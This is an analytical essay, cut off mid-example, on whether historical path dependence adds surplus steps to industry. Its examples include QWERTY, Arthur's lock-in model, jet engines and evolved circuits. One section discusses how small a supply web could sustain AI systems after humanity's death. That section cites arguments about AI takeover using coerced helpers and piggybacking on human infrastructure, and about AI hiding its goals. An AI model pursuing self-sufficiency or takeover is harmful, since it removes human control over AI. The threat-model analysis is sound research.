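# Whether history explains the form of industry or its amount of complexity

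## The two views and what turns on them

A supply web is all the processes, materials and machines needed to make a set of goods, directly or indirectly, including the machines that make the machines. The chips that run AI models have one of the longest supply webs. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asked what AI systems would need to keep reproducing after the last person had died. Part of Cotra's answer is a chain that starts at mines of high-purity quartz. The AI systems would have to turn the quartz into silicon wafers, pattern the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up giant buildings for the chips and build power plants to run them. Each step has its own supply web. A lithography machine needs lenses, lasers and vacuum pumps, and the pump factory needs steel, bearings and oil. The web also contains loops, since a modern steelworks needs chips.

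Much of this web looks the way it does because of the order in which people happened to invent and build things. The dispute is over how much that history added to its size. The form-only view is that history determined which methods industry uses but added little to the number of steps. The accumulation view is that history also left behind layers and workarounds that make industry much more complex than its task requires. The two views predict different things about an industrial base that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, might design from scratch. If the form-only view is right, that industrial base would look strange to us but need about as many steps as ours. If the accumulation view is right, it could need considerably fewer.

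### Path dependence and the keyboard

Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and needs. The standard example comes from the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars, the arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when a typist hit keys in quick succession. Over the next six years, Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout.

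At the start of the 1880s the United States held not much more than 5,000 of these machines. Rival makers were soon selling typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some of them with a more sensible arrangement of keys. But touch typing, which appeared late in that decade, grew up on Remington's keyboard. Typists had a reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, offices had a reason to buy the layout that most typists knew, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. This is lock-in: a technology stays in use because switching is costly, even where another would serve as well or better. (Economists have since built formal models of it.)

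Economists disagree about how harmful the lock-in was. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout was recovered within ten days of work. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found those experiments dubious and, as Douglas Puffert reports in *Path Dependence*, pointed to ergonomic studies that found Dvorak's advantage was two to six per cent at most.

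Neither side disputes that a Dvorak keyboard has the same number of keys as a QWERTY one, and this fact is more telling for the question of complexity. Apple built a switch into its IIc computer that changed one layout to the other. Accident determined how the keys were arranged without changing how many there were. Railway gauge is a similar case. George Stephenson adopted the width of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways he knew near Newcastle. According to Puffert, most engineering opinion since has favoured a broader gauge, but a broader railway would still have two rails.

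The keyboard also suggests the opposing view. QWERTY began partly as a workaround for jamming typebars, and it outlived them. Keeping it added no keys, because a keyboard has to have some arrangement. But if a chemical plant changes its ore and keeps a purification step for an impurity that has disappeared, the plant has a step it no longer needs. The two views disagree, roughly, about whether industry is mostly made of obsolete arrangements or also contains many obsolete steps. The concept of path dependence doesn't settle this. David (2005), in *Path dependence*, separated the general property from what he called "QWERTY-effects", in which markets lock in to an inefficient outcome, so a process can be path dependent without having those effects.

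### Three measures that can disagree

Complexity here has to be expressed as a number, and there are at least three candidates. The step count is the number of distinct operations between raw materials and a finished product, at a stated level of detail. The number of distinct inputs is the number of different entries across all the recipes in the web, where a recipe lists the inputs and equipment for making one good. The length of the longest chain is the largest number of operations that must happen one after another.

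These can rank the same two designs differently. Suppose design A is a single line of ten operations, nearly all of which need a new reagent. Design B has three branches of four operations each, plus two operations that join the branches. All three branches start from the same material and share their reagents.

| Measure (invented figures) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Step count | 10 | 14 |
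| Distinct inputs | 9 | 5 |
| Longest chain | 10 | 6 |

Design A is simpler by step count and more complex by the other two measures. Which measure matters depends on the purpose. If each operation loses a tenth of the material, about 35 per cent survives ten operations in a row and about 53 per cent survives six. This is why chemists often prefer branched routes even when they take more reactions in total. Someone who has to find, mine and store every ingredient will care more about distinct inputs, while someone who has to build and staff a machine for each operation will care about the step count.

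The phrase "at a stated level of detail" is also necessary, because the number of steps depends on what counts as one. *The chemistry and biology of mycolactones*, a review of ways to synthesise a family of bacterial toxins, compares routes by counting one step whenever a starting substance becomes a product without any workup (isolation and cleaning) in between, however many chemical transformations that involves. Counting each transformation separately would give higher totals for the same routes. The count can vary much more in industry, where "make steel" can be one step or several hundred.

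With a measure and a level of detail fixed, it is possible to write

C = M + E

where C is the observed complexity, M is the minimum complexity and E is the excess. The minimum is the smallest step count, or number of distinct inputs, with which a stated task can be done at a stated performance. The excess is whatever remains. Anyone with enough patience can count C. The trouble is that nobody observes M or E separately, and the two views are claims about how C divides between them.

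### The premises

The form-only argument runs as follows.

1. For most industrial tasks, many different designs lie close to the minimum complexity.
2. Surplus steps cost money, so trial and error and competition between firms have brought existing methods close to that minimum.
3. A fresh design would therefore be another member of the same crowded group, different in form and similar in length.

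The claim that many different near-minimal designs exist explains why a redesign could look so unfamiliar, but it doesn't show that the redesign would be no shorter. That conclusion depends entirely on the claim that search and competition have already brought existing methods near the minimum. If they have, there is little left to remove, however many alternatives exist.

People who hold the accumulation view reject that claim about search. They can grant that many good designs exist and that accident determined which were adopted, but they deny that the result is near the minimum. When a process misbehaves, it is easier to add something, such as a filter, a coating or an inspection, than to remove an old step, because other steps have come to depend on the old one and several parties may have to change at once. Competition also penalises cost rather than length, so a surplus step that costs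 little can stay for decades. If additions outpace removals for long enough, E grows.

The form-only side has a fair answer to some of this. Engineers do remove steps, sometimes many, and a firm that runs an unnecessary furnace pays for it every day. This argument is most convincing inside a single plant, where one owner bears the cost of a surplus step and has the authority to remove it, and weaker for the whole supply web. David noted that while typewriter makers designed their machines, "the larger system of production was nobody's design." No firm pays for the length of the entire web in a way that would lead it to redesign mining, refining and machine building together. So the search claim might hold for individual plants but not for the web, and the form-only view requires it to hold for both.

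### Agreement between histories

A natural way to test the search claim is to compare separate histories. If several countries or firms developed an industry mostly independently and ended up with about the same number of steps, that looks like evidence that they had all reached the minimum.

It is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose three separate human histories make the same product in 97, 100 and 104 steps, while the true minimum is 40. (The numbers are invented.) The histories agree to within a few per cent, and more than half of each is excess. To see how this can happen, split the excess of history *i* into a part *b* that all the histories share and a part *d* of its own:

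C*ᵢ* = M + *b* + *dᵢ*

Subtracting one history from another cancels both M and *b*, leaving only the difference between the individual parts, which is at most seven steps in this example. The comparison can't reveal the shared part, which could be as large as 57 steps, so histories can agree closely even if they share a large excess. Such an excess need not be a coincidence, because in all human histories people start from hand tools, improve existing processes piece by piece, build for human operators and stop improving when further savings are no longer worth the effort.

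Agreement between the histories is still some evidence. If they used very different methods and still arrived at the same length, a common minimum is one explanation, and anyone who attributes the agreement to a common bias should be able to say what the bias is. Disagreement is far more informative. A fourth history with only 60 steps would prove that the first has at least 37 surplus steps, because the minimum can't be longer than any working design, whereas no number of long designs can rule out a shorter one.

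Mathematics has a real example of the mistaken inference. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² single-digit multiplications, and people have used that method or something like it for some 4,000 years. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2019), the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured in 1956 that no method could do fundamentally better. He reasoned, according to the University of Seville's *Multiplication is easier than you might think*, that somebody would already have found a better method if one existed. He presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in 1960, and Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, refuted it within about a week.

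Karatsuba's trick uses only school algebra. Cut each number into a front half and a back half, so that the first is *p*B + *q* and the second is *r*B + *s*, where B is a power of ten. Their product is

*pr*B² + (*ps* + *qr*)B + *qs*

which seems to need four smaller multiplications: *pr*, *ps*, *qr* and *qs*. But the middle bracket equals (*p* + *q*)(*r* + *s*) − *pr* − *qs*, and the last two terms are already to hand. Three multiplications are enough. Apply the same trick to the halves, and to the halves of the halves, and the savings compound. The Conversation's *Multiplication of two numbers is easy, right?* gives nine multiplications instead of 16 for four-digit numbers, and about 17 times fewer for numbers with a thousand digits. It calls Kolmogorov's reasoning an argument from ignorance.

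The case applies only partly to industry. Karatsuba's method does more additions than the school method, so it is shorter only when measured by the number of multiplications. And before computers, hardly anyone needed to multiply thousand-digit numbers, so people did very little hard searching for a shorter method in those 4,000 years. Steelmakers, by contrast, have always paid for every surplus step. But the episode does refute the general rule that long and widespread use shows that a method is near the minimum.

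A chemical example is closer to manufacturing. By 2016, nine research groups had worked out laboratory routes to the cancer drug Taxol: six complete syntheses and three "formal" ones, which stop at a compound that an earlier route had already converted to Taxol. Every route took at least 37 steps, according to *Cascade Metathesis Reactions for the Synthesis of Taxane and Isotaxane Derivatives*. Yew trees make the same molecule in at least 18 enzymatic steps, according to *Engineering the paclitaxel biosynthetic pathway in Physcomitrium patens*. This difference doesn't show that half the chemists' steps were unnecessary, because the tree starts from different materials, 18 is only a minimum, and the enzymes are made by living cells, a process that no laboratory count includes. The nine groups could also read one another's papers, so their routes don't have nine separate histories. Still, the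 comparison makes it hard to argue that the molecule itself requires 37 or more steps.

### Where a shorter industry could come from

Even a much shorter industry would not by itself vindicate the accumulation view, because the minimum can move. It depends on the task, T, and on the physical principles that engineers know how to use, K. The earlier equation then becomes

C = M(T, K) + E

and C can fall in three ways.

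Removing historical excess lowers E. The designer drops steps that were never necessary, while the task and the known physics stay the same. Karatsuba's discovery is an example, since he used algebra that had been available for centuries.

A requirement change alters T. It reduces complexity because industry has to do less, or something different. For example, it may no longer have to house human workers. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts large efficiency gains of this sort. Most physical equipment today has to suit human operators, and a fully robotic economy could relax that constraint. A factory without canteens, lighting or breathable air would be simpler than ours, but this would not show that ours contained mistakes, because ours has to accommodate people.

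New physical principles enlarge K. Forethought treats nanotechnology, in which very small machines build structures at the atomic scale, as a separate stage after robot factories. Cotra speculates that AI systems may eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which copy themselves within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. Such machines might replace most of today's industrial web by a route that was not open to the people who built it.

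Path dependence bears only on E. People arguing about superintelligence can easily miss this, as when someone cites a self-copying microbe as proof that human industry is bloated, or rejects the claim of bloat because they reject the microbe example. An AI could shorten industry enormously through T and K even if the form-only view were entirely correct about E. The boundaries are sometimes unclear, since it can be hard to tell whether a new process uses a new principle or rearranges old ones. Anyone who claims that history made industry too long still has to hold the task and the physics fixed.

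### How small a base could sustain AI without people

The size of the minimum affects how long AI systems will need human beings. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every person died. AI systems that wiped out humanity before reaching that point would also cause their own end.

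Some writers have found this reassuring. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI which killed everyone in a society much like today's would probably doom itself. The graphics processors it would depend on last about five to seven years. Replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the knowledge it requires is in the heads of engineers who learned it by apprenticeship. The AI could practise first but, according to the post, people would notice it learning to run a chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. A similar post on a personal blog, dnhkng's *Silicon Leash*, predicts that the dependence will last at least a decade.

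Both arguments assume that an AI would have to master today's supply web. If the accumulation view is right, an AI would have to master less, perhaps much less.

The same assumption underlies *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a fuller exchange on the subject between Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years. He gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never does.

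Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks poor control software is the main reason humanoid robots aren't useful yet, and that software is improving fast. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because human hands are extraordinarily sensitive and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor isn't economical. They also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on that knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could recover the rest through reading and trial and error.

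Lee's other argument is about the number of distinct inputs that industry uses. Cotra asks whether an AI civilisation with millions of robots could get by with only thousands of people. Lee says no, because a modern civilisation has "a lot of different products with a lot of different inputs", and the odd jobs that robots can't finish are spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. The force of this argument depends on how many of those inputs are necessary. If a redesigned industrial base needed a tenth as many, most of the scattered mines and repair jobs would no longer be needed. Lee comes close to considering such a redesign when he remarks that cheap robots with clumsy hands might still do most tasks if somebody rebuilt the world's machines with bigger knobs, but that would change the equipment at each step without removing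 any steps.

Neither Cotra nor Lee estimates how far the web could shrink. Cotra would most like to have a detailed map of the AI production stack, showing how many bodies, machines and power plants it takes to sustain the present AI population. She guesses that tens of millions of people are necessary today, and Lee agrees. The number matters to her because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for an AI takeover. Such a map would be valuable, but it would measure C, and a planner who wanted to know how low the number could go would still need M.

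If the form-only view is right and M is nearly as large as C, that is less comforting than it first appears, because an AI need not start from nothing. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it was self-sufficient. It could take control of existing industrial machines, using robots to build better robot factories or DNA-synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology. Forethought describes a related process in which no single robot copies itself but a whole array of factories does so collectively, and it tentatively puts the first doubling at around a year. On either account, people have already done most of the work of building the long web that industry requires.

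The length of the supply web still matters under this reply. An AI that inherits a long web has to run and repair all of it, including the mine in Chile, and it needs people until it can do that. If the form-only view is true, the AI depends on people for longer, unless requirement changes or new principles shorten that period. But people would not necessarily control an AI that depended on them. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did key physical tasks for them. A long web would give such an AI a reason to keep its workers alive, but the workers would have no particular say in what they were working for.

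## What economic theory says about lock-in and excess steps

The economist W. Brian Arthur developed the usual formal model of lock-in. He described it in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and he recalls in *Interview with W. Brian Arthur* that three journals in succession rejected it. One of them, the *Economic Journal*, eventually published *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

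### Two technologies and two types of adopter

Technologies A and B do the same job. Firms arrive one at a time, in random order, each with a worn-out machine to replace. Each firm adopts the technology that pays it more at that moment and keeps it. Half the firms, type R, are better suited to A, and the other half, type S, to B. Each technology also pays more as more firms adopt it, for instance because users learn how to improve it.

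Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| Invented figures | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R firm | 20 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 13 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |
| S firm | 15 + 2 for each earlier adopter of A | 20 + 2 for each earlier adopter of B |

At first R firms choose A and S firms choose B, so the lead rises and falls depending on which type happens to arrive. An S firm gives up 5 by taking A, and each adopter in A's lead is worth 2 to it. Once A leads by three firms, the first whole number above 5/2, S firms also choose A and its lead can only grow. R firms give up 7 by taking B, so B needs a lead of four firms, the first whole number above 7/2. In general, a technology locks in when its lead reaches the first whole number above *g*/*v*, where *g* is what firms that initially prefer the other technology give up by switching and *v* is the value to them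 of one more adopter.

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, treats the lead as a random walk that stops when it reaches either barrier. With these figures, A wins in four out of seven histories, and the walk lasts 12 adoptions on average. An observer who knows every payoff can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one. If the payoffs fell with adoption instead, each technology would become less attractive as it got ahead, and the market would split about evenly whatever order the adopters arrived in.

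The model compares payoffs, not step counts, and a technology with a higher payoff may have more steps than its rival, fewer, or the same number. Some of Arthur's examples concern only form. The Florence cathedral clock of 1433 had hands that turned anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550, and a clock needs no extra wheels to run that way. He also suggests that steam cars might have been preferable to petrol cars if they had received equal development. The NASA study he cites for this compares weight and fuel cost, so it doesn't show which car takes fewer operations to make.

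### What happens when steps cost money

The model can account for step count if each extra step lowers the payoff. If A needs two more steps than B, and each lowers its user's payoff by 1, A's payoffs fall to 18 for R firms and 13 for S firms. A now needs a lead of four to win and B needs only three, so A's chance of winning drops from 4/7 to 3/7. With six extra steps, it drops to 1/7. With eight, even the first R firm prefers B, so no firm adopts A.

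So a technology with extra costly steps can still win the market, but only if it doesn't have too many. Once it has won, it can have more and still keep its position. If A is 50 firms ahead, that lead is worth 100 to each newcomer. Under the original payoffs, someone could then make B 90 steps shorter than A and still attract no one. This example exaggerates the danger of lock-in, because real gains from adoption usually level off. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market when the gains from learning run out.

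I think another restriction matters more for industry. A lead keeps a surplus step in place only if removing the step means leaving the technology that everyone shares. A railway would lose its connections if it changed its gauge, but it can stop painting its sleepers and keep every benefit of the common gauge.

### How much excess can survive

Suppose a surplus step costs *s* a year to run and F, once, to remove. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a saving that continues for ever is worth *s*/*r* today. An owner who knows about the step and wants to maximise profit keeps it only while

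*s*/*r* < F

*QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of notes on the literature, gives the same condition in words: people stay with an inferior technology when switching costs more than the discounted gain.

A chemical plant might have a washing stage that it no longer needs. If the stage costs $200,000 a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent, a permanent saving is worth $2 million. Removing the stage would cost $1.5 million in new pipes, product tests and a few weeks of lost output. The owner removes it because the saving exceeds the cost. If the plant has only ten years left, the saving is worth about $1.23 million, so the owner keeps the stage.

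Whoever builds the next plant has no old pipes to tear out and can omit an unnecessary stage from the start. The old plant may run beside the new one for years, because a firm keeps old equipment while its running cost is below the full cost of a replacement, including construction (Liebowitz and Margolis, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*). But this excess should disappear as the equipment wears out, provided somebody knows the step is unnecessary.

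A shared standard is harder to abandon. Suppose 100 firms trade a half-finished material with one another, and their common specification requires a needless drying step. The step again costs each firm $200,000 a year, or $2 million in present value, while converting one plant costs only $500,000. If all the firms convert together, each gains $1.5 million and the group gains $150 million.

A firm that converts alone can no longer trade with the other 99. Call that loss L and put it at $5 million. The firm would spend $5.5 million to save $2 million, so it stays put, and so does everyone else. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, since no firm can do better by changing on its own, even though all of them would be better off if they changed together. The condition for the step to survive is now

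*s*/*r* < F + L

Without the trading loss, the step could survive only if it cost a firm less than $50,000 a year. The trading loss raises that limit to $550,000. Firms also aren't much more likely to drop the step when their plants wear out, because a new plant still has to meet the old specification.

If the trading loss is proportional to the number of firms on the other standard, the change becomes worthwhile for the rest once a little over 35 of the 100 have moved. Getting the first 35 to move is difficult because they must negotiate, test the new material, perhaps run both standards for a while, and agree on who pays. Puffert describes the same problem for railways, where coordination adds to the cost of converting track and rolling stock.

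These conditions limit how much each surplus step can cost, but not how many there can be. Suppose an industry has 1,000 surplus steps that each cost $1,000 a year and would cost $20,000 to remove. All of them survive, because removing one would save only $10,000 in present value. Together they waste $1 million a year, which might be a trivial share of the industry's costs even if they make up a large share of its steps. Competition can therefore bring an industry close to minimum cost while leaving it more complex than it needs to be.

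### The objection that remediable errors are rare

Liebowitz and Margolis think economists have been too quick to infer inefficiency from path dependence. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with stories about the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats.

| Degree | Meaning | How the video story would have to go |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early choices had lasting effects, with no loss of efficiency | The formats were equally good and chance picked VHS |
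| Second | The choice looks inferior in hindsight, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax later proved better in ways that early buyers could not foresee |
| Third | People knew of a better, achievable alternative and failed to take it | Most buyers preferred Betamax but did not know that others did too |

Only the third degree involves an error that somebody could have remedied, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that such errors should be rare because an unexploited improvement is an opportunity for profit. In one of Arthur's examples, everyone chooses technology A because it yields 10 to its first adopter and technology B yields only 4, even though B yields more once over 30 firms have adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that whoever owns B, through a patent for example, could subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. For a remediable error to persist,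 somebody must know that B is better but fail to profit from it, while the adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoff.

The history of video recorders supports them. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines with a four-hour recording time in the summer of 1977, and within months they were outselling Betamax. The main technical difference was VHS's larger cassette, which held more tape. Betamax's substantial lead did not protect it from a format with a longer recording time, although most of the market's eventual customers had yet to buy a machine.

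David answers that a shortage of proven errors doesn't show that history has little influence, because path dependence is different from inefficient lock-in. He also argued in his 1985 article on the keyboard that decentralised decisions were enough to keep an industry on the wrong system.

Arthur had addressed part of the objection in his 1989 article, before Liebowitz and Margolis made it. He argued that foresight does not always help, because expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. If everyone expects A to win, everyone has a reason to buy A, even if the expectation has little basis. His model also assumes that the technologies are open to all, so there is no owner to pay the subsidy. That assumption is a poor fit for patented video formats but a much better one for a track gauge or a grade of steel.

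Arthur also thought that the most common real cases matched none of his models. In these cases, people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time those conditions change, the technology has acquired users and supporting machinery. His examples are the programming language FORTRAN and the American colour television system. Liebowitz and Margolis could accept most such cases as second-degree path dependence, since the original choice was reasonable.

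### A planner who bears no coordination cost

Much of the disagreement is about what to count as a cost. Liebowitz and Margolis count the expense of bringing people to an agreement like any other cost. Suppose it would cost $160 million to get the 100 firms to agree on a new specification, and the change would bring them only $150 million. On this accounting, the firms are right to keep the old one and there is no remediable error, even though all 100 plants still have a drying step that the product doesn't need.

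Excess complexity includes surplus steps regardless of what it would cost to remove them, so an industry can have no remediable error and still have many of them. A planner who controlled all 100 plants could convert them for $500,000 each without negotiating with anyone. A planner building the industry from scratch would avoid even that cost and could leave out every surplus step it knew about, including the thousand cheap ones that no existing firm would bother to remove.

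The objection therefore supports the form-only view less than it seems to. It gives good reason to doubt that today's firms are ignoring large, easy savings. But it gives little evidence about how few steps a fresh design could need, because a fresh design avoids most of the costs that justify keeping old steps.

A better defence of the form-only view is that the planner still has to discover which steps are unnecessary and prove that the product works without them. A shorter process may exist but be extremely hard to find. Even here the planner has an advantage of scale. If finding and testing a process without the drying step costs $50 million, no single firm will do it to save $2 million, unless it can sell the result to the others. A planner with 100 plants to build would save $200 million. But we can't determine from economic theory whether a shorter process exists.

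### Structural deepening and the jet engine

Lock-in explains why old steps stay, and Arthur's later work on technology offers an explanation of how they were added. Engineers push a machine to perform better until some part of it reaches a limit. They may then replace the part with a better one or add a new system to get round the limit. Arthur (2008), in *Technologies and Improvement*, calls the second option structural deepening. The added system has limits of its own, and in time engineers add further systems to it.

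His main example is the jet engine. The British engineer Frank Whittle designed the original in the early 1930s, and its prototype had a single moving part, a compressor joined to a turbine. Later designers wanted higher pressure, so they used many compressors in a row. These had to work at different speeds and altitudes, so the designers added adjustable guide vanes to regulate the incoming air, and a control system to move the vanes. High-pressure air could now surge backwards through the engine, so they added bleed valves to release it, along with sensors and controls for the valves.

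Arthur says that Whittle's 1936 jet engine prototype had a few hundred parts, and that a modern jet engine has more than 22,000 and produces 40 to 50 times the power. He cites no source for the part counts, so they are best treated as rough figures.

The jet engine replaced the piston aircraft engine of the 1930s, which Arthur calls "incurably complicated" in *Why Do Things Become More Complex?* (1993), though he gives no part count for it. A piston engine uses connecting rods and a crankshaft to turn the back-and-forth motion of many pistons into rotation, and it opens and closes valves for every cylinder. Whittle's jet engine burned its fuel in a continuous stream and needed none of these parts. Arthur sees a general cycle in which a technology gathers parts until a simpler principle replaces it, and then the replacement gathers parts too. He thinks complexity usually increases over time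 despite these replacements.

People who hold the accumulation view can point to the piston engine. Its makers were under intense commercial and military pressure to improve it, and they kept adding to it. The jet engine was simpler, but as Arthur writes in *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, it did not arise from a steady accumulation of changes to the piston engine. If improvement by small steps missed such a large simplification in this case, it may have missed others.

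Those who think history explains only the form of industry can reply that the jet changed more than the number of parts. It suited faster and higher flight, and it depended on compressors and heat-resistant metals that earlier engineers didn't have. In the earlier equation, both the task and the known physics had changed, so the minimum had changed too. A simpler engine may also need a longer supply web if its turbine blades require alloys that are hard to make, and a count of the engine's parts wouldn't include that.

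The growth to 22,000 parts can be read in the same two ways. The added parts improved performance, though to the accumulation side they look like layers of workarounds. *Trimming Evolution Patterns For Complex Systems* (2000) presents the growing complexity of gas turbines alongside large gains since the 1930s in thrust for a given weight and in fuel economy. An engineer who removed the blade cooling would have to run the engine cooler and lose some of those gains. Whittle's engine had a few hundred parts but was much weaker, so its part count can't serve as the minimum for a modern engine.

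Aircraft engines are also unlikely to contain much excess, since an airline pays to carry every useless kilogram on every flight. Arthur makes the general point that growing complexity yields an efficient machine where something weeds out useless functions, and "merely encumbers" where nothing does. His example of encumbrance is Stanford University, which had 12 administrators in 1896 and, by his account, more in 1993 than the British had running India in the 1830s. A supply web probably lies between the engine and the university. Its owners pay for each furnace, but a redundant inspection or an obsolete purity grade doesn't add to a fuel bill the way excess weight on an aircraft does.

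### Essential and accidental complexity

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks distinguished the essential complexity of the problem a program has to solve from the accidental complexity that comes from how people produce the program, such as having to write it in a clumsy language. His distinction resembles the one between minimum and excess. Brooks used it to argue against hopes of a sudden tenfold gain in programmers' productivity. Unless accidental work took up more than nine-tenths of their effort, removing all of it could not make them ten times as productive.

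The same arithmetic applies to a supply web. If half its steps are unnecessary, a perfect redesign halves the number of steps. For a tenfold reduction to come solely from removing steps left over from history, nine in ten steps would have to be unnecessary.

It is hard to decide which steps are essential, because that depends on how one states the task. Brooks treated the complexity of conforming to existing institutions and interfaces as essential to software, even though many of them are arbitrary. This makes sense for a programmer who can't change them, but the same complexity would be accidental to somebody who could redesign the institutions as well.

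In industry, a step that is essential to a narrowly defined task is often accidental to a broader one. Suppose a mill dries its ore because the smelter next door accepts only dry ore. If the task is to supply that smelter, drying is essential. If the task is to make copper, a designer could choose a smelter that takes wet ore, and drying may turn out to be accidental. If the task is to carry electricity, the designer could use aluminium, and the whole copper works becomes optional. But switching to aluminium does not correct the history of copper-making, because the task no longer requires copper.

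## Simulations and organisms whose history can be repeated or stripped away

Researchers can repeat the history of simulated technologies, evolving computer programs and bacteria, and can remove parts from the results. Nobody can restart the steel industry in 1850 to see how many steps its methods would end up with, or remove steps from today's steel industry until it stops working. Repeated runs show how much the outcome depends on the order of events. If a system still works after parts are removed, what remains puts an upper limit on the minimum complexity its task requires. Researchers can also hold the task constant, which is rarely possible in industry.

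### Circuits made from earlier circuits

Arthur's model of competing technologies gives each technology a payoff but no parts to count. Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, used technologies that do have parts. They had a computer invent logic circuits, chosen because a program can check exactly what a circuit does.

In most of their experiments, each run starts from a single component, the NAND gate, which has two inputs and outputs "false" only when both are true. Enough NAND gates can make any logic circuit. The run also has a fixed list of needs, which are useful functions such as negation, comparing two numbers, and adding numbers of up to eight binary digits. The program then repeats four steps.

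1. It picks between 2 and 12 components at random, from the gate and the circuits it has already kept, and wires them together at random without loops.
2. It works out the new circuit's truth table (its output for every possible input) and compares this with the list of needs.
3. It keeps the circuit if it comes closer to some need than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job as an existing circuit at a lower cost.
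4. A circuit that beats an old one replaces it at once, including inside every other circuit that contained the old one. The new circuit also becomes a component for later steps.

Runs of Arthur and Polak's program produced circuits as complicated as a four-digit adder within 250,000 steps by first meeting simpler needs. When they used a short list of needs for building adders and left out the full adder, which adds two digits and a carry, the program failed to find even a two-digit adder in a million steps.

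In Arthur's later account, *An Experiment in Evolution*, different runs produced the same simple circuits in different orders, so they often built the complicated ones from different parts. He compares this to a society that makes its tools of bronze because it happened to discover bronze before iron. So far this is what the form-only view would predict.

But the order can also affect size. In some runs, implication ("if *x* then *y*") appeared before negation, although implication takes two NAND gates and negation only one. Negation can be made from implication, because "*x* implies false" is true exactly when *x* is false, but a circuit that does this has one surplus gate for each negation. In one run that Arthur and Polak followed in detail, many circuits came to use implication, and then fewer did as negation and other smaller components became available. A version of implication with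 three redundant inputs and some unneeded parts eventually disappeared. One four-digit adder contained a three-digit adder that was connected to nothing. Arthur and Polak report that such leftovers "usually disappear" as smaller circuits replace the ones that contain them.

The model therefore produces excess and then removes most of the visible excess. It can do so because every component adds to a circuit's cost, and replacement is free and happens everywhere at once. In the terms used earlier for a surplus industrial step, the cost of removing it (F) and the loss from leaving a shared standard (L) are both zero. The program drops a surplus part, however small its cost, as soon as it finds an equivalent circuit without it.

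Even so, the original cost rule doesn't count every gate. Once the program has stored a circuit as a component, the circuit's cost is the number of components used directly to build it. A circuit made of three components with four gates each has 12 gates but costs 3. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, reran a modified version of the model in which the cost was the total number of gates. In 20 runs of 100,000 steps each, the program kept finding equivalent circuits with fewer gates. The circuits they replaced therefore had surplus gates, which took a long time to remove even though the model counted every gate and allowed circuits to be replaced freely. Neither version measures how far the final circuits were from the smallest possible ones, and Arthur and Polak said explicitly that they were not trying to design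 efficient circuits.

### Programs that grow when length is free

In genetic programming, a computer generates a population of random programs, tests them on a task, and makes a new generation by recombining pieces of the better ones. When length is not penalized, the programs tend to grow far longer than the task requires over many generations, which researchers call bloat.

Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs to steer an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection for performance. They found that selection caused the programs to grow. They explain that the search eventually finds mostly new versions of solutions it already has. Any given solution has many more long versions than short ones, so a search that favours neither will drift towards the long ones. According to *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), Walter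 Tackett had found in 1994 that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when performance had no effect on selection. These results are some evidence against the argument that competition keeps industry lean, because stronger competition made the programs longer. But the programs competed only on performance, whereas firms also compete on cost.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let the process run much longer. His programs had six inputs and had to output one of four of them, selected by the other two. A program's score was the number of input combinations, out of 64, that it answered correctly, and its length didn't matter until it reached a limit of a million instructions. In a typical run, all 500 programs first had perfect scores in generation 312. A typical program from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions,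 of which only 111 could affect the output.

Those 111 were not the minimum either. To pass on *y* when *s* is true and *x* when *s* is false, it is enough to write

NAND(NAND(*s*, *y*), NAND(NAND(*s*, *s*), *x*))

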